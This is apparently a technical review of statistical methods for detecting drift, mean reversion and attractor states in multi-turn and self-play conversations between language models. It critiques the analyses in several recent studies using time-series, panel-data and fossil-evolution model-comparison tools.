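Some studies measure the size of each step but not its direction. Dasgupta (2026), in *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation*, added up the distances between successive sentences in books and in model-written texts. The method compares the average distance in neighbouring blocks of sentences. If the distances are independent, the difference between blocks shrinks as the inverse square root of block length, an exponent of −0.5. The average exponent was −0.384 for human texts and −0.381 for texts by Claude 3 Opus. Shuffling the sentences produced memoryless behaviour, so sentence order matters in both. But a distance is the same whichever way the text moves, so a text that circles back and one that keeps moving away can give the same result.

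Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, used a similar test on MoltBook, a discussion site whose participants are all AI agents. They trained word embeddings on each of the site's first eight weeks and measured how far about 200 fast-changing words moved from one week to the next. They correlated each word's movement in one week with its movement in the following week. The average correlation was 0.167 on MoltBook, compared with 0.313 and 0.622 on two human discussion sites, Reddit and PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board with 19 years of data. When they shuffled the order of the weeks to test for chance, the correlations on Reddit and PTT were higher than chance would produce (p < 0.001), but MoltBook's was not (p = 0.41).

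The shuffle is a sensible comparison because a positive correlation can arise without any memory. An odd week, perhaps one with little text, is far from both the week before and the week after, so it produces two large movements in a row whatever the order of the weeks. One unusually short message would have the same effect in a conversation.

The study provides limited evidence about direction. Lin and colleagues write that they chose step size because their hypothesis concerned magnitude, but they then describe the result as an absence of "directional structure". A word could move in the same direction every week by irregular amounts, and its step sizes could still have a correlation of zero.

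The series are also very short, with only seven movements per word over eight weeks. When Lin and colleagues cut PTT's data into windows of eight slices, its average fell to 0.039, so windows that short would have hidden the strongest time dependence in the study. Reddit's average over such windows was 0.021, below MoltBook's 0.167, although Lin and colleagues cite this comparison to support the opposite finding. A new human forum did have a significant correlation of 0.082 in its first eight weeks, which is some evidence that a site's youth does not explain the difference.

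Lin and colleagues also describe a second shuffle, in which they randomly reordered the weeks and measured the distance between neighbours again. Reordering should increase this distance, because neighbouring weeks in any continuous path are closer than random pairs, but it fell from 0.226 to 0.101 on MoltBook and from 0.111 to 0.017 on PTT. The drop would make sense if the procedure had moved individual occurrences of words between weeks, as its name, "token-shuffle", suggests. The null model would then describe weeks that don't differ, and an observed distance larger than the null model's would establish only that word use changed.

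### The embedding model and the two speakers

The choice of embedding can reverse a result. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text (2026)* compared human authors' writing over time with matched texts from three language models, using 412 pairs per model. In a sentence embedding that represents meaning, the human paths were longer than the models' and ended farther from their start. In an embedding based on word counts, the human path was longer in only 19 to 31 percent of pairs. Human and model paths were about equally winding in the sentence embedding, with the human path scoring higher in 49 to 54 percent of pairs.

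Embeddings of the same type agree better. Dasgupta obtained consistent exponents with several sentence-embedding models. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems (2026)* repeated its trajectory analysis with another company's embedding model and found substantially the same results. These checks are useful, but models trained for similar purposes may miss similar features of the text. Word count or message length, as in Tacheny's paraphrase loop, is a more independent check.

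Embeddings can also make a sudden change look gradual. *Chaos in reason (2026)* measured how far a model's reasoning runs diverged after small differences at the start. The runs separated in jumps in the model's internal activations, but noticeably more smoothly in sentence embeddings of the same text. A gradual curve in embedding space is therefore weak evidence against an absorbing state, which a conversation enters abruptly.

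Pooling two speakers' messages can create a pattern that neither speaker has. Suppose one speaker's messages stay at +1 on some scale and the other's stay at −1, perhaps because one asks questions and the other answers. The combined series jumps by 2 at every turn, with a step correlation of −1. The conversation appears to oscillate, although neither speaker moves. A rolling mean over two or four messages removes the gap between the speakers, but a rolling mean over three leaves a third of it.

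The safest approach is to track each speaker separately, measuring steps between that speaker's consecutive messages. *The AI's Poker Face* measured each speaker's distance from the initial context separately and found that people moved more than the model in every condition. In the "too far" condition, the model began to move toward the user in later turns, which a pooled average could have hidden. Self-play needs the same separation, because two copies of one model can settle into different roles.

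## Levelling off: testing whether drift stays within bounds

A random walk has no level to return to, so its spread keeps growing with every turn. *Drift No More?* (Dongre et al., October 2025) reports that drift in conversations instead settles at a finite level, and that reminders of the original goal lower that level. Its main statistical evidence is the regression of step on position, which can in principle distinguish a pull from a push or a random walk. But in a series of only eight turns, the regression also tends to show a pull where none exists.

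### The divergence measure and the two tasks

At each turn, the test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, receive the same conversation history, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is computed by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the test model's probability to the reference's for each token, then averaging these values, weighted by the test model's probabilities. If the test model gives two tokens 80 and 20 percent and the reference gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is 0.19. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit.

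The divergence measures the distance between two models, not the distance from the start of the conversation. If both models become more informal in response to the same history, the divergence stays flat while the conversation drifts. A test model whose phrasing differs from GPT-4.1's will also have a high divergence at turn 1, before any drift. GPT-4.1 receives the original goal along with the history, which may keep it steadier, but it is only a proxy for staying on task.

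The first task is the eight-turn test described earlier, in which a model must keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone despite requests for a different style. In one condition, reminders of the rules appear at turns 3 and 6. The second task uses τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The test model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the reminders appear at turns 4 and 7. Without reminders, the average divergence on τ-bench was between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models tested and stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns.

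Dongre and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the divergence D(t) can be from its equilibrium D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

Here ε is the largest possible noise, δ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the gap shrinks each turn. The derivation assumes that the gap shrinks, so it can't be evidence that it does. The formula also fails when δ is larger than ε, the case meant to show that reminders lower the equilibrium, because the right-hand side eventually becomes negative and a distance cannot. Dongre and colleagues call the bound interpretive and do not claim that it describes all models, so the evidence for levelling off has to come from the data.

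### What the fitted slopes imply

The published fits for the rewriting task use the equation ΔD = a + bD, where ΔD is the change in divergence from one turn to the next. They cover two Llama models and GPT-4.1 itself. The slope b equals φ − 1 in the recurrence used earlier, and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b. The t-statistics in the last column follow from the published R² values and the seven data points in each fit.

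| Model | Reminders | Slope b | φ = 1 + b | Estimated level | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 | −2.4 |

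The rank correlations between D and ΔD reveal the number of points. With seven points, Spearman's rank correlation can only be a multiple of 1/28. The six published values are −0.321, −0.893, −0.750, −0.536, −0.893 and −0.821, which are −9, −25, −21, −15, −25 and −23 twenty-eighths. Eight turns give seven changes, so each fit apparently used a single series of eight values, probably an average over conversations. (Dongre and colleagues describe these correlations as below −0.7, but two of the six are not.)

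They interpret any negative slope as a restoring force. But the equation multiplies each deviation from the equilibrium by φ, so deviations shrink only if φ is between −1 and 1, which requires b to be between −2 and 0. The slope of −2.444 is outside this range, so the fitted equation describes growing swings, not an equilibrium. A value 1 unit above the equilibrium would move to 1.44 below it, then 2.09 above it, and would be 13 units away after seven turns. The reminders may be responsible, because they push the divergence down at two turns, and fitting a straight line to all turns does not separate those drops and rebounds from the model's own behavior.

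A slope near −1 means φ is close to 0, so the series consists of independent draws around a fixed level. The conversation is already at that level on the first turn, so it does not drift before stabilizing.

The R² values also fit this description. When successive values are independent draws from the same distribution, half the variance of the change between them comes from the earlier value, so a regression of change on level should have an R² of about 0.5. For both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, R² was 0.494. Dongre and colleagues cite their R² values of 0.28 to 0.72 as support for their linear model, but independent draws would produce similar R² values.

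The fit for GPT-4.1 gives some idea of the measurement noise. A model compared with itself should have a divergence of zero, and Dongre and colleagues put GPT-4.1's below 0.05 over ten turns. Yet the fit gives a level of 1.8, with one value 5.8 away from the fitted line. Whatever caused that discrepancy could also affect the figures for the other models.

### What the reminders changed

With the reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. That rise is small compared with the scatter around the fitted line, which had a standard deviation of 4 to 5, so it is best read as no detectable change.

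The τ-bench results are more consistent. With reminders, average divergence fell by 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 6 percent for Qwen 2 7B and 12 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's o1 model also scored each simulated customer from 1 to 5 on how well its messages fit its profile, its goal and the conversation. The average score rose from 2.8 to 3.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.9 to 3.4 for Qwen 2 7B and from 2.7 to 3.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns was probably larger.

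The better scores are the clearest evidence that the reminders helped, but they don't show that the reminders changed an equilibrium. A customer that has just reread its goal is likely to restate it, which would raise the score at that turn alone. In some runs the divergence started to rise again after a reminder. If φ is close to 0, as several of the fits suggest, the effect of a single push should disappear by the next turn. A lasting improvement would then have to come from the reminder's text, which remains in the transcript.

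### Why short series slope downward

A regression of change on level has a negative slope for most short random walks because it compares each value with the average of the whole series, including later values. If a walk happens to move up, its early values are below that average and come before upward steps, so the walk appears to return toward the average. The same happens in reverse if it moves down.

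A random walk of eight values whose steps have variance 1 shows the size of the effect. The first seven values are the positions before each change, so the regression subtracts their average from each of them. The expected sum of squares around that average is (7² − 1)/6, or 8. Each step is independent of the positions before it, but the average contains later positions, which include the step. The expected sum of products of position and next step is therefore −3 instead of 0. Dividing −3 by 8 gives −0.375, the slope that a regression would find if it pooled a very large number of such walks, each around its own average.

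The bias is larger for a single walk. With normally distributed steps, eight-value walks have an average slope of −0.53, and 92.5 percent of them have a negative slope. Six independent walks would all have negative slopes 63 percent of the time, so the negative slopes in the table are almost no evidence of a pull. Dongre and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations, and the slopes stayed negative throughout. But resampling cannot remove this bias, because every resampled series still has only eight turns.

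The steepness of the slopes is more informative. Only about one random walk in eight has a slope of −1 or steeper, yet five of the six published slopes are that steep. If the series were independent of each other, random walks would produce this result less than once in a thousand times. The series probably weren't independent, since all the models faced the same sequence of requests, but a random walk is still a poor explanation. Independent draws around a fixed level fit much better. In a series this short, such draws have an average slope of −8/7, or −1.14, and the three published slopes without reminders average −1.15.

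The bias remains a problem in somewhat longer conversations. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) describes the usual estimates as severely biased in small samples and gives examples with series of 15 and 30 values. It corrects the bias by modelling the true coefficient as a function of the estimated one. With eight values, the estimated φ averages 0.47 for a random walk and, if the conversation starts near its resting level, about 0.3 for a mean-reverting process with a true φ of 0.8. Single estimates vary by more than that difference, so no correction can distinguish the two processes using only one conversation of this length.

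### The Dickey–Fuller test

In 1979, the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed a test that accounts for this bias. It uses the same regression and t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error. The null hypothesis is that φ = 1, known as a unit root. Because the t-statistic is usually negative even for a random walk, rejecting the null hypothesis requires a more negative value than in an ordinary regression.

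MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, used large simulations to calculate these thresholds and summarized them in a formula. At the 5 percent level, for a regression with a constant, the threshold is −2.86 for a very long series, −2.96 for 30 changes and −3.02 for 20. For seven changes the formula gives −3.48, which is an extrapolation because the simulations began at 20 changes, but the threshold clearly becomes more negative as the series gets shorter.

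Five of the six series in the table have t-statistics below −2.02, the threshold for an ordinary one-sided t-test with seven points. Only Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, at −3.6, is below the stricter threshold of −3.48. For the other five, the regression alone does not rule out a random walk. A series that fails the test may still have a resting level, because the test has little power in short series. It would miss a pull of φ = 0.8 in most 30-turn conversations, unless they started far from their resting level.

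MacKinnon points out that the test's usual thresholds assume a random walk without a steady push, and that adding a time trend to the regression removes this problem. The threshold for 30 changes then becomes −3.57. The version with a trend is usually better for conversations, because a steady push is one possible explanation for the drift. It can also distinguish a conversation that fluctuates around a steadily rising line from one that wanders away from it.

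### Testing for explosive growth

The Dickey–Fuller test checks whether a slope is too negative for a random walk. Self-reinforcement would make the slope positive, so the test for it uses the other end of the same distribution. Only 7.5 percent of eight-value random walks have a positive slope, so the threshold at the 5 percent level is just above zero. None of the six published slopes is positive, so they provide no evidence of explosive growth.

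The study could detect fast growth more easily than slow growth. If deviations grew by 50 percent per turn, an early deviation would become 17 times as large over seven turns, which should have been visible. At 10 percent per turn (φ = 1.1), it would only double, and the spread after eight turns would be only about 1.5 times that of a random walk. The study therefore supports the claim that no rapid runaway growth occurred over the few turns observed, even as the user's requests became stronger, but slow self-reinforcement could have gone unnoticed.

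A test on a whole conversation can also miss growth that stops at a ceiling. In the logistic example described earlier, the steps grow until about turn 10 and then shrink, so a test on all 30 turns would mix the two phases and might well report a pull. Economists have the same difficulty with stock market bubbles, which grow and then collapse. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2009), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, addressed it with a recursive version of the right-tailed test. They began with an early part of the series, repeated the test after adding each new observation, and used the largest statistic. The point at which the statistic first crosses its threshold estimates when the growth began. In a conversation, the earliest window would need perhaps ten turns to be informative, so a phase that ends by turn 10 would be hard to detect. Measuring several messages or passages within each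 turn would help only if they added new information.

### Pooling many short conversations

A researcher who can't lengthen the conversations can run more of them. *Inference for unit roots in dynamic panels where the time dimension is fixed* (Harris and Tzavalis, 1999) presents a unit-root test for many short series. The test estimates one slope for all the series while giving each its own average, then subtracts the bias that a random walk would produce. For eight turns, that bias is the −0.375 derived above.

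With 100 conversations of eight turns, the pooled slope of a random walk has a chance error of about 0.04. Mean reversion with φ = 0.8 would give a pooled slope of about −0.51, even if every conversation started near its resting level. This differs from the slope expected under a random walk by 0.14, more than three times the chance error, so the test would nearly always detect it. Fitting the equation to the average of the same 100 conversations would lose most of this information. Averaging cancels the random differences between conversations and leaves mainly their shared movements, many of which may come from the user's requests at particular turns.

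Those common movements also violate the test's assumption that the series are independent. If every conversation receives the same provocative request at turn 5, they may all jump together. Subtracting the average across conversations at each turn removes such jumps, but it also removes any push the conversations share.

According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the test can have a badly wrong error rate when there are fewer than 10 or 15 periods, and a small change to the formula reduces the problem. Simulating random walks with the same number of turns and conversations is a good way to check the error rate. Some conversations also end early, as they did when the Claude Opus 4 instances could stop talking. *XTMUNITROOT* (Roudane, 2026) provides a version of the test for series with missing values. But if conversations tend to end when they have drifted far, the remaining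 ones will seem more stable than they are.

### Comparing several models at once

A unit-root test assumes a random walk unless the data reject it, which favors the random walk in short conversations. The palaeontologist Gene Hunt proposed an alternative for fossil measurements, such as the size of a tooth in successive layers of rock. His method, described in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006), fits each candidate process to the data and compares how well they fit. It treats no candidate as the null hypothesis, an advantage that *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences* emphasizes.

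The comparison starts with the likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed data under a given model. Hunt and Carrano (2010), in *Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)*, give the formula for one step Δx, when the model predicts a normal distribution with mean M and variance V:

log L = −½ log(2πV) − (Δx − M)²/(2V)

A random walk predicts M = 0. Directional change predicts M = μ, a constant average step. Stasis treats the values as independent draws around a level θ, so the expected step from x is M = θ − x. For each model, a researcher finds the parameters that maximize the total log L over all steps. This always favors models with more parameters, so the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each parameter. The AIC equals 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of parameters and log L is the maximized total. A lower AIC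 is better.

Short series need a larger penalty. With seven steps, the usual correction brings the penalty to 2.8 for a random walk (one parameter), 7 for directional change or stasis (two parameters), and 14 for mean reversion (three parameters). Directional change must therefore raise the log-likelihood by 2.1 to match the random walk's score.

*Drift No More?* gives the R² values and slopes needed to apply this comparison to the three series without reminders. Stasis scores better than the random walk by at least 0.5 points for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, which is negligible, and by at least 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which makes stasis about five times as likely to be the better approximation. Stasis also scores better than mean reversion in all three series, because mean reversion's extra parameter improves the fit too little to justify its penalty. So the data lean toward bounded fluctuation,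 as Dongre and colleagues claim, but do not support a gradual approach to an equilibrium.

Stasis and mean reversion are easy to confuse because both keep a conversation within bounds. According to *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, an analysis of body size in fossil colonies, the mean-reverting model should fit best when a series starts away from its long-run level and moves toward it. In a conversation, most of the evidence of that movement would be in the early turns. A study that leaves them out will tend to find stasis whether or not the conversation drifted beforehand.

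Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, tested Hunt's method on simulated series of known type, with 5 to 200 points. With five points, the method favored the random walk in every simulation, even when the true process was strongly directional. The small-sample penalty can account for this, because with only four steps directional change has to improve the log-likelihood by 6. The method identified all the longer directional series with high confidence. Stasis was harder to recognize. Static series of up to 15 points could be mistaken for random walks, and support for stasis exceeded 90 percent only with more than 25 points. An eight-turn conversation is therefore too short for this comparison, but a 30-turn one may be long enough.

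When the true process was a random walk, support for the random walk model fell as the series got longer, from more than 80 percent in most series of five points to an average of 60 percent at 200 points. This follows from how the models are related, though Hohmann and colleagues found it surprising. A random walk is directional change with μ = 0, so the directional model can always fit at least as well. The random walk model can score better by no more than the penalty for the directional model's one extra parameter, which limits its support to 73 percent in a long series. Support of 65 percent for a random walk in a long conversation is therefore close to the maximum and does not indicate a poor fit.

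Applying the method to many conversations is simple because the log-likelihoods of independent conversations add up. With the steady push of 0.1 per turn and noise of 0.5, including the push improves the log-likelihood over 30 steps by only about 0.6, less than the 1 point needed to justify an extra parameter under the uncorrected AIC. With seven conversations, the improvement is about 4.1, and the directional model's AIC is roughly 6 points lower.

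Hunt also compares a model in which all series share the same parameters with one in which each has its own. This comparison is useful when conversations move consistently but in different directions. Their average step would be near zero, so a directional model with shared parameters would look no better than a random walk, while separate steps would improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. That result would suggest that something in each conversation determines its direction, perhaps the opening prompt or an early chance event. Rerunning each opening with several seeds would help separate the two.

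Measurement error complicates all these fits. In fossils it comes from having few specimens in each layer, and the method adds a known error variance to V. Ergon simulated 1,000 ten-point series with realistically large errors, and in 397 of them the estimated variance of the steps was negative. A variance can't be negative, so the researcher has to set it to zero. In a conversation, the error comes from incidental wording, which a researcher can measure directly by generating perhaps ten alternative replies from the same history at each turn. The variance among those replies then replaces the variance among specimens. If the fit omits this error variance, a random walk with noisy wording can look like stasis.

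Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted the three models to more than 250 series of evolving traits in fossils. Directional change was the best-supported model in only 5 percent of them, although steady trends had long been a common description of fossil evolution. A random walk or stasis fitted most of the series better. This result suggests how much comparing models can change an impression formed from individual cases. A comparable survey of long AI conversations would need measurements from every turn, because the three models can't be fitted to endpoints alone.

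## Convergence: comparing conversations from different seeds and openings

Many studies record only where conversations end, but endpoints from several runs can still be evidence of a pull. The usual argument is that a random walk would spread the conversations further apart, so if they start apart and end close together, something must have pulled them together. How well this argument holds depends on whether the runs differ in seed, opening prompt or model.

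### From closeness to a pull

Runs that differ only in their seed begin with the same message, so if they end close together, this shows only that they did not spread out, perhaps because their random steps were small. Random walks with steps of 0.05 would have a spread of only 0.27 after 30 turns. A researcher therefore has to compare the endpoints with those of simulated walks whose steps are as large as the real ones.

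Different openings make a stronger test. Suppose two conversations follow the recurrence x(t+1) = c + φx(t) + noise from different starting values. Subtracting one recurrence from the other removes c, the steady push that affects both equally, so apart from noise, the gap between the conversations is multiplied by φ each turn. The gap closes only if φ is between −1 and 1.

In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation among reruns of one opening, and "gap" is the difference between the average positions of two openings that start 4 units apart.

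| Kind of change | Noise per turn | Spread of reruns at turn 30 | Gap between openings at turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Steady push | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Steady push with little noise | 0.15 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Mean reversion (φ = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.8 | Less than 0.01 |
| Self-reinforcement (φ = 1.1) | 0.5 | 19 | 70 |

Reruns from the same opening end up as close together under a push with little noise as under a pull with more noise, but only the pull brings conversations from the two different openings together.

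An absorbing state can also close the gap. If each conversation stays where it started until it falls into a common state, with a 5 percent chance of doing so each turn, the average gap shrinks by 5 percent per turn, from 4 to 0.9 by turn 30. This is exactly what would happen under mean reversion with φ = 0.95. Distinguishing the two processes requires looking at individual runs, because under absorption each run either has not moved or has closed its gap in a single jump.

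Comparing different models can show that the model affects where conversations end up, but not that either model's conversations converge. Two models with different steady pushes, for example, would move apart from a common start for as long as the conversations lasted.

A good design runs each of several openings with several seeds. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes 50 conversations that began with 50 different sentences, ten each from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels. Each sentence was used only once, so a difference between two endpoints could come from the sentence or from chance. Running each sentence with five seeds would separate the two effects.

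### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping's self-play debates cover 20 topics, from zoos and school uniforms to the death penalty. Each debate opens with a neutral statement that mentions an argument on each side. One instance of the model receives a system prompt with reasons to support the proposal, and the other receives reasons to oppose it. The endpoint is the last responses after 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5, because of its cost), averaged over the two roles.

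The models' average paths begin in a shared region and separate over the turns. Ko and Geiping conclude that the endpoints are specific to the model rather than to the topic. Their main numerical evidence is a separation score. For each model A, they take the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divide by A's spread, the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. They take a score above 1 as a sign that the nearest other model is farther away than A's spread. All eight models in their tables score between 1.50 and 4.08.

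But this score is above 1 for any two sets of points. The difference between an endpoint a of model A and an endpoint b of model B has three parts: a's deviation from A's centre, the difference between the two centres, and b's deviation from B's centre. Deviations from a centre average to zero, so the cross-terms vanish when these differences are squared and averaged. What remains is

score = (D² + W(A) + W(B)) / W(A)

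where D is the distance between the centres and W is each model's spread. Two identical clouds, with D = 0 and equal spreads, would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score, 4.08, but GPT-4o mini, its nearest rival, has twice its spread. The score would therefore be 2.99 even if their centres coincided.

The appendix includes a centre-based score, which measures the rival's endpoints from A's centre. It equals the first score minus 1, so it still includes the rival's spread. The spreads are also published, so readers can subtract that part to get D²/W(A). The F-ratio divides the variance between the eight models' centres by each model's own spread.

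| Model | Separation score | Centre-based score | D²/W(A) | F-ratio | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.09 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
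| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Only Gemini and Claude Haiku have a squared centre distance larger than their own spread. The models still differ, because the observed squared distances are at least about five times what chance would produce if the models behaved identically, given 20 topics per model. Two clouds can be separate even when the ratio of squared distance to spread is only 0.3. If a model's spread is divided evenly among 40 dimensions, little of it lies along the line between the two centres, which would then be more than three standard deviations apart. Setting some endpoints aside and counting how often the nearest centre belongs to the right model would test this directly.

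The two-dimensional plots make the separation between models look much cleaner than it is, because they keep 35 percent of the variance between models but only 3 to 10 percent of the spread within each one. Every F-ratio in the plotted plane is above 5. The silhouette score, a related measure that ranges from −1 to 1, compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gives a silhouette score of only 0.066, even in the plotted plane.

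Grouping the endpoints by topic gives −0.032, which Ko and Geiping interpret as a sign that the endpoints are organized by model rather than topic. That result is largely built into the method, because subtracting each topic's average embedding gives all topics the same average position, so they can hardly form separate groups afterwards. A debate about zoos may well end with a message about zoos, but the analysis covers only what remains after removing the subject, which is mostly how a model discusses it.

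The last column of the table is the most direct test of convergence because it compares the spread across topics at the end with the spread at the start. The debates moved closer together for three models and farther apart for five. For those five, the endpoints depend on the topic more than the starting points did, even after the subtraction. Ko and Geiping acknowledge this and describe broad regions rather than single points.

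However, the baseline is questionable. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at turn 1 (0.3132), which suggests that turn 1 is the fixed opening statement. These statements follow a template, so their spread may be unusually small. The models' first replies would be a fairer baseline.

Two checks support the weaker claim that each model's endpoints are reproducible. When both instances had the neutral role of discussant, the models' paths still separated into different regions. When selected debates ran with three seeds, the repeated runs ended in comparable regions. Both results appear only as plots, and the seed check compares runs with the same start. The pattern broadly held with a second embedding model.

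The models also moved in a common direction, which is visible in the content of the debates but not in the geometry. A language model scored each turn's agreement with the previous one on a scale from −1 to 1. Across conversations, including mixed-play, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and a similar score for positive sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.48. As neutral discussants, the models settled at different stances on a five-point scale, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, so opinions did not simply become more extreme.

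### Dialogues that open with "Hello!"

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports self-play without assigned positions. Seven models each held five 60-message dialogues, all opening with "Hello!". A prompt gave both instances "complete freedom" to explore any topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the "spiritual bliss" phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

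The researchers also surveyed six of these models after each dialogue, and 21 of those 30 dialogues ended in bliss. The four bliss models can account for at most 20, so Grok or GPT-4.1 nano, which usually end elsewhere, must have reached bliss at least once.

The researchers infer that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, because models reach it from different starting points. But those starting points differ by model, and three of the seven models mostly ended elsewhere. All 35 dialogues also began with the same prompt and opening. Extra runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash provide a better test, because they kept the prompt but changed the first message to an arithmetic problem. None of these three dialogues reached bliss, while all five that began with "Hello!" did. If the opening made no difference, the probability of a split this extreme would be 1 in 56. Bliss therefore looks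 like the endpoint for one set of openings, and the arithmetic problem probably lies outside its basin.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript and classified its final phase as one of six ordered phases, from "initialization" to "symbolic compression". The last two counted as bliss. Because a dialogue winding down into farewells can resemble symbolic compression, the researchers accepted that label only if a second model had assigned phase 4 or above to at least four consecutive stretches before the closing repetition.

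The scale does not cover other endpoints. In one Grok dialogue, the two instances drifted into an imaginary lawsuit about a flood, and message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge labelled it phase 1, initialization, although it had settled as firmly as many of the blissful dialogues.

The researchers also plotted the phase's rate of change against the phase and found that the rate approached zero in the bliss phases. They take this as consistent with a stable endpoint. But phase 6 is the top of the scale, so any dialogue that reaches it has to stop rising, whatever the cause.

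### How much five runs can establish

The conversation is the right unit for counting evidence because the messages within it depend on one another. The 35 conversations contain 2,065 messages after the shared opening. If the messages within each conversation were nearly identical, treating them as independent would make the estimated errors almost eight times too small. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* uses the conversation as the unit when testing how conversations change survey answers.

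Five successes in five runs leave the true rate uncertain. A model that reached bliss in 48 percent of its conversations would still do so five times in a row 2.5 percent of the time, so 48 percent is the lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval. Raising that lower limit to 90 percent would take 36 successes in 36 runs. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of Anthropic's published Claude Opus 4 conversations, which puts the lower limit for that result at 98 percent. The three arithmetic dialogues are even weaker evidence than the five successes, since a model that reached bliss 70 percent of the time could fail to reach it three times in a row. The evidence that the opening made a difference is stronger than the evidence for either rate.

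Pooling the four models gives a larger sample, but it doesn't narrow the estimate for any one of them. It also can't show how common the bliss state is among models in general, because the sample for that question is seven models, some of which share a developer and much of their training data.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), a study of agreement between language models, found that individual conversations vary widely while the aggregate follows simple Markov chain dynamics. Aggregates are useful for prediction, but they can hide how individual conversations moved. With the absorbing state described above, for example, each run jumps once, but the average across runs is a smooth curve. Researchers who publish an average trajectory should publish the separate runs too.

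### Telephone-game chains

Chains of rewritten texts allow much larger experiments because each step is short. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started from 20 human-written texts, chosen to vary widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. A model received a text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, and passed only its output to the next instance of the same model. Each chain ran for 50 steps, with five seeds per text. Six models and three instructions gave 1,800 chains in the crossed design of openings and seeds.

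To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

If the same line described each further 50 steps, the values would approach I/(1 − s) whenever s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this level the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. A strength of 1 means the starting text has no linear influence on the final value. Under a random walk or a steady push, the difference between two starting texts would persist, so s would be 1 and the strength 0.

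This method is consistent with the recurrence used throughout. If every step multiplies deviations by φ, then s equals φ⁵⁰ and the position is the resting level c/(1 − φ). A strength of 0.5 corresponds to φ = 0.986, so 50 steps can reveal a pull that closes only 1.4 percent of the gap at each step.

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had a slope between −1 and 1, and therefore an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest for toxicity and for the instruction to continue the text, and weakest for the instruction to rephrase it. In most combinations, the texts after many steps also differed significantly from those after one step.

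Strength measures how little the endpoint depends on the starting point, and it can be high without any pull. Toxicity, for example, is scored from 0 to 1. A random walk that takes steps of about 0.1 and bounces off both ends of that scale would have a strength of roughly 0.9 after 50 steps, because it would have crossed the whole range by then. Its endpoints, however, would be spread evenly across the scale. The real toxicity scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero, which a bounded random walk does not explain. High strength is therefore convincing evidence of a pull only when the endpoints are also close together.

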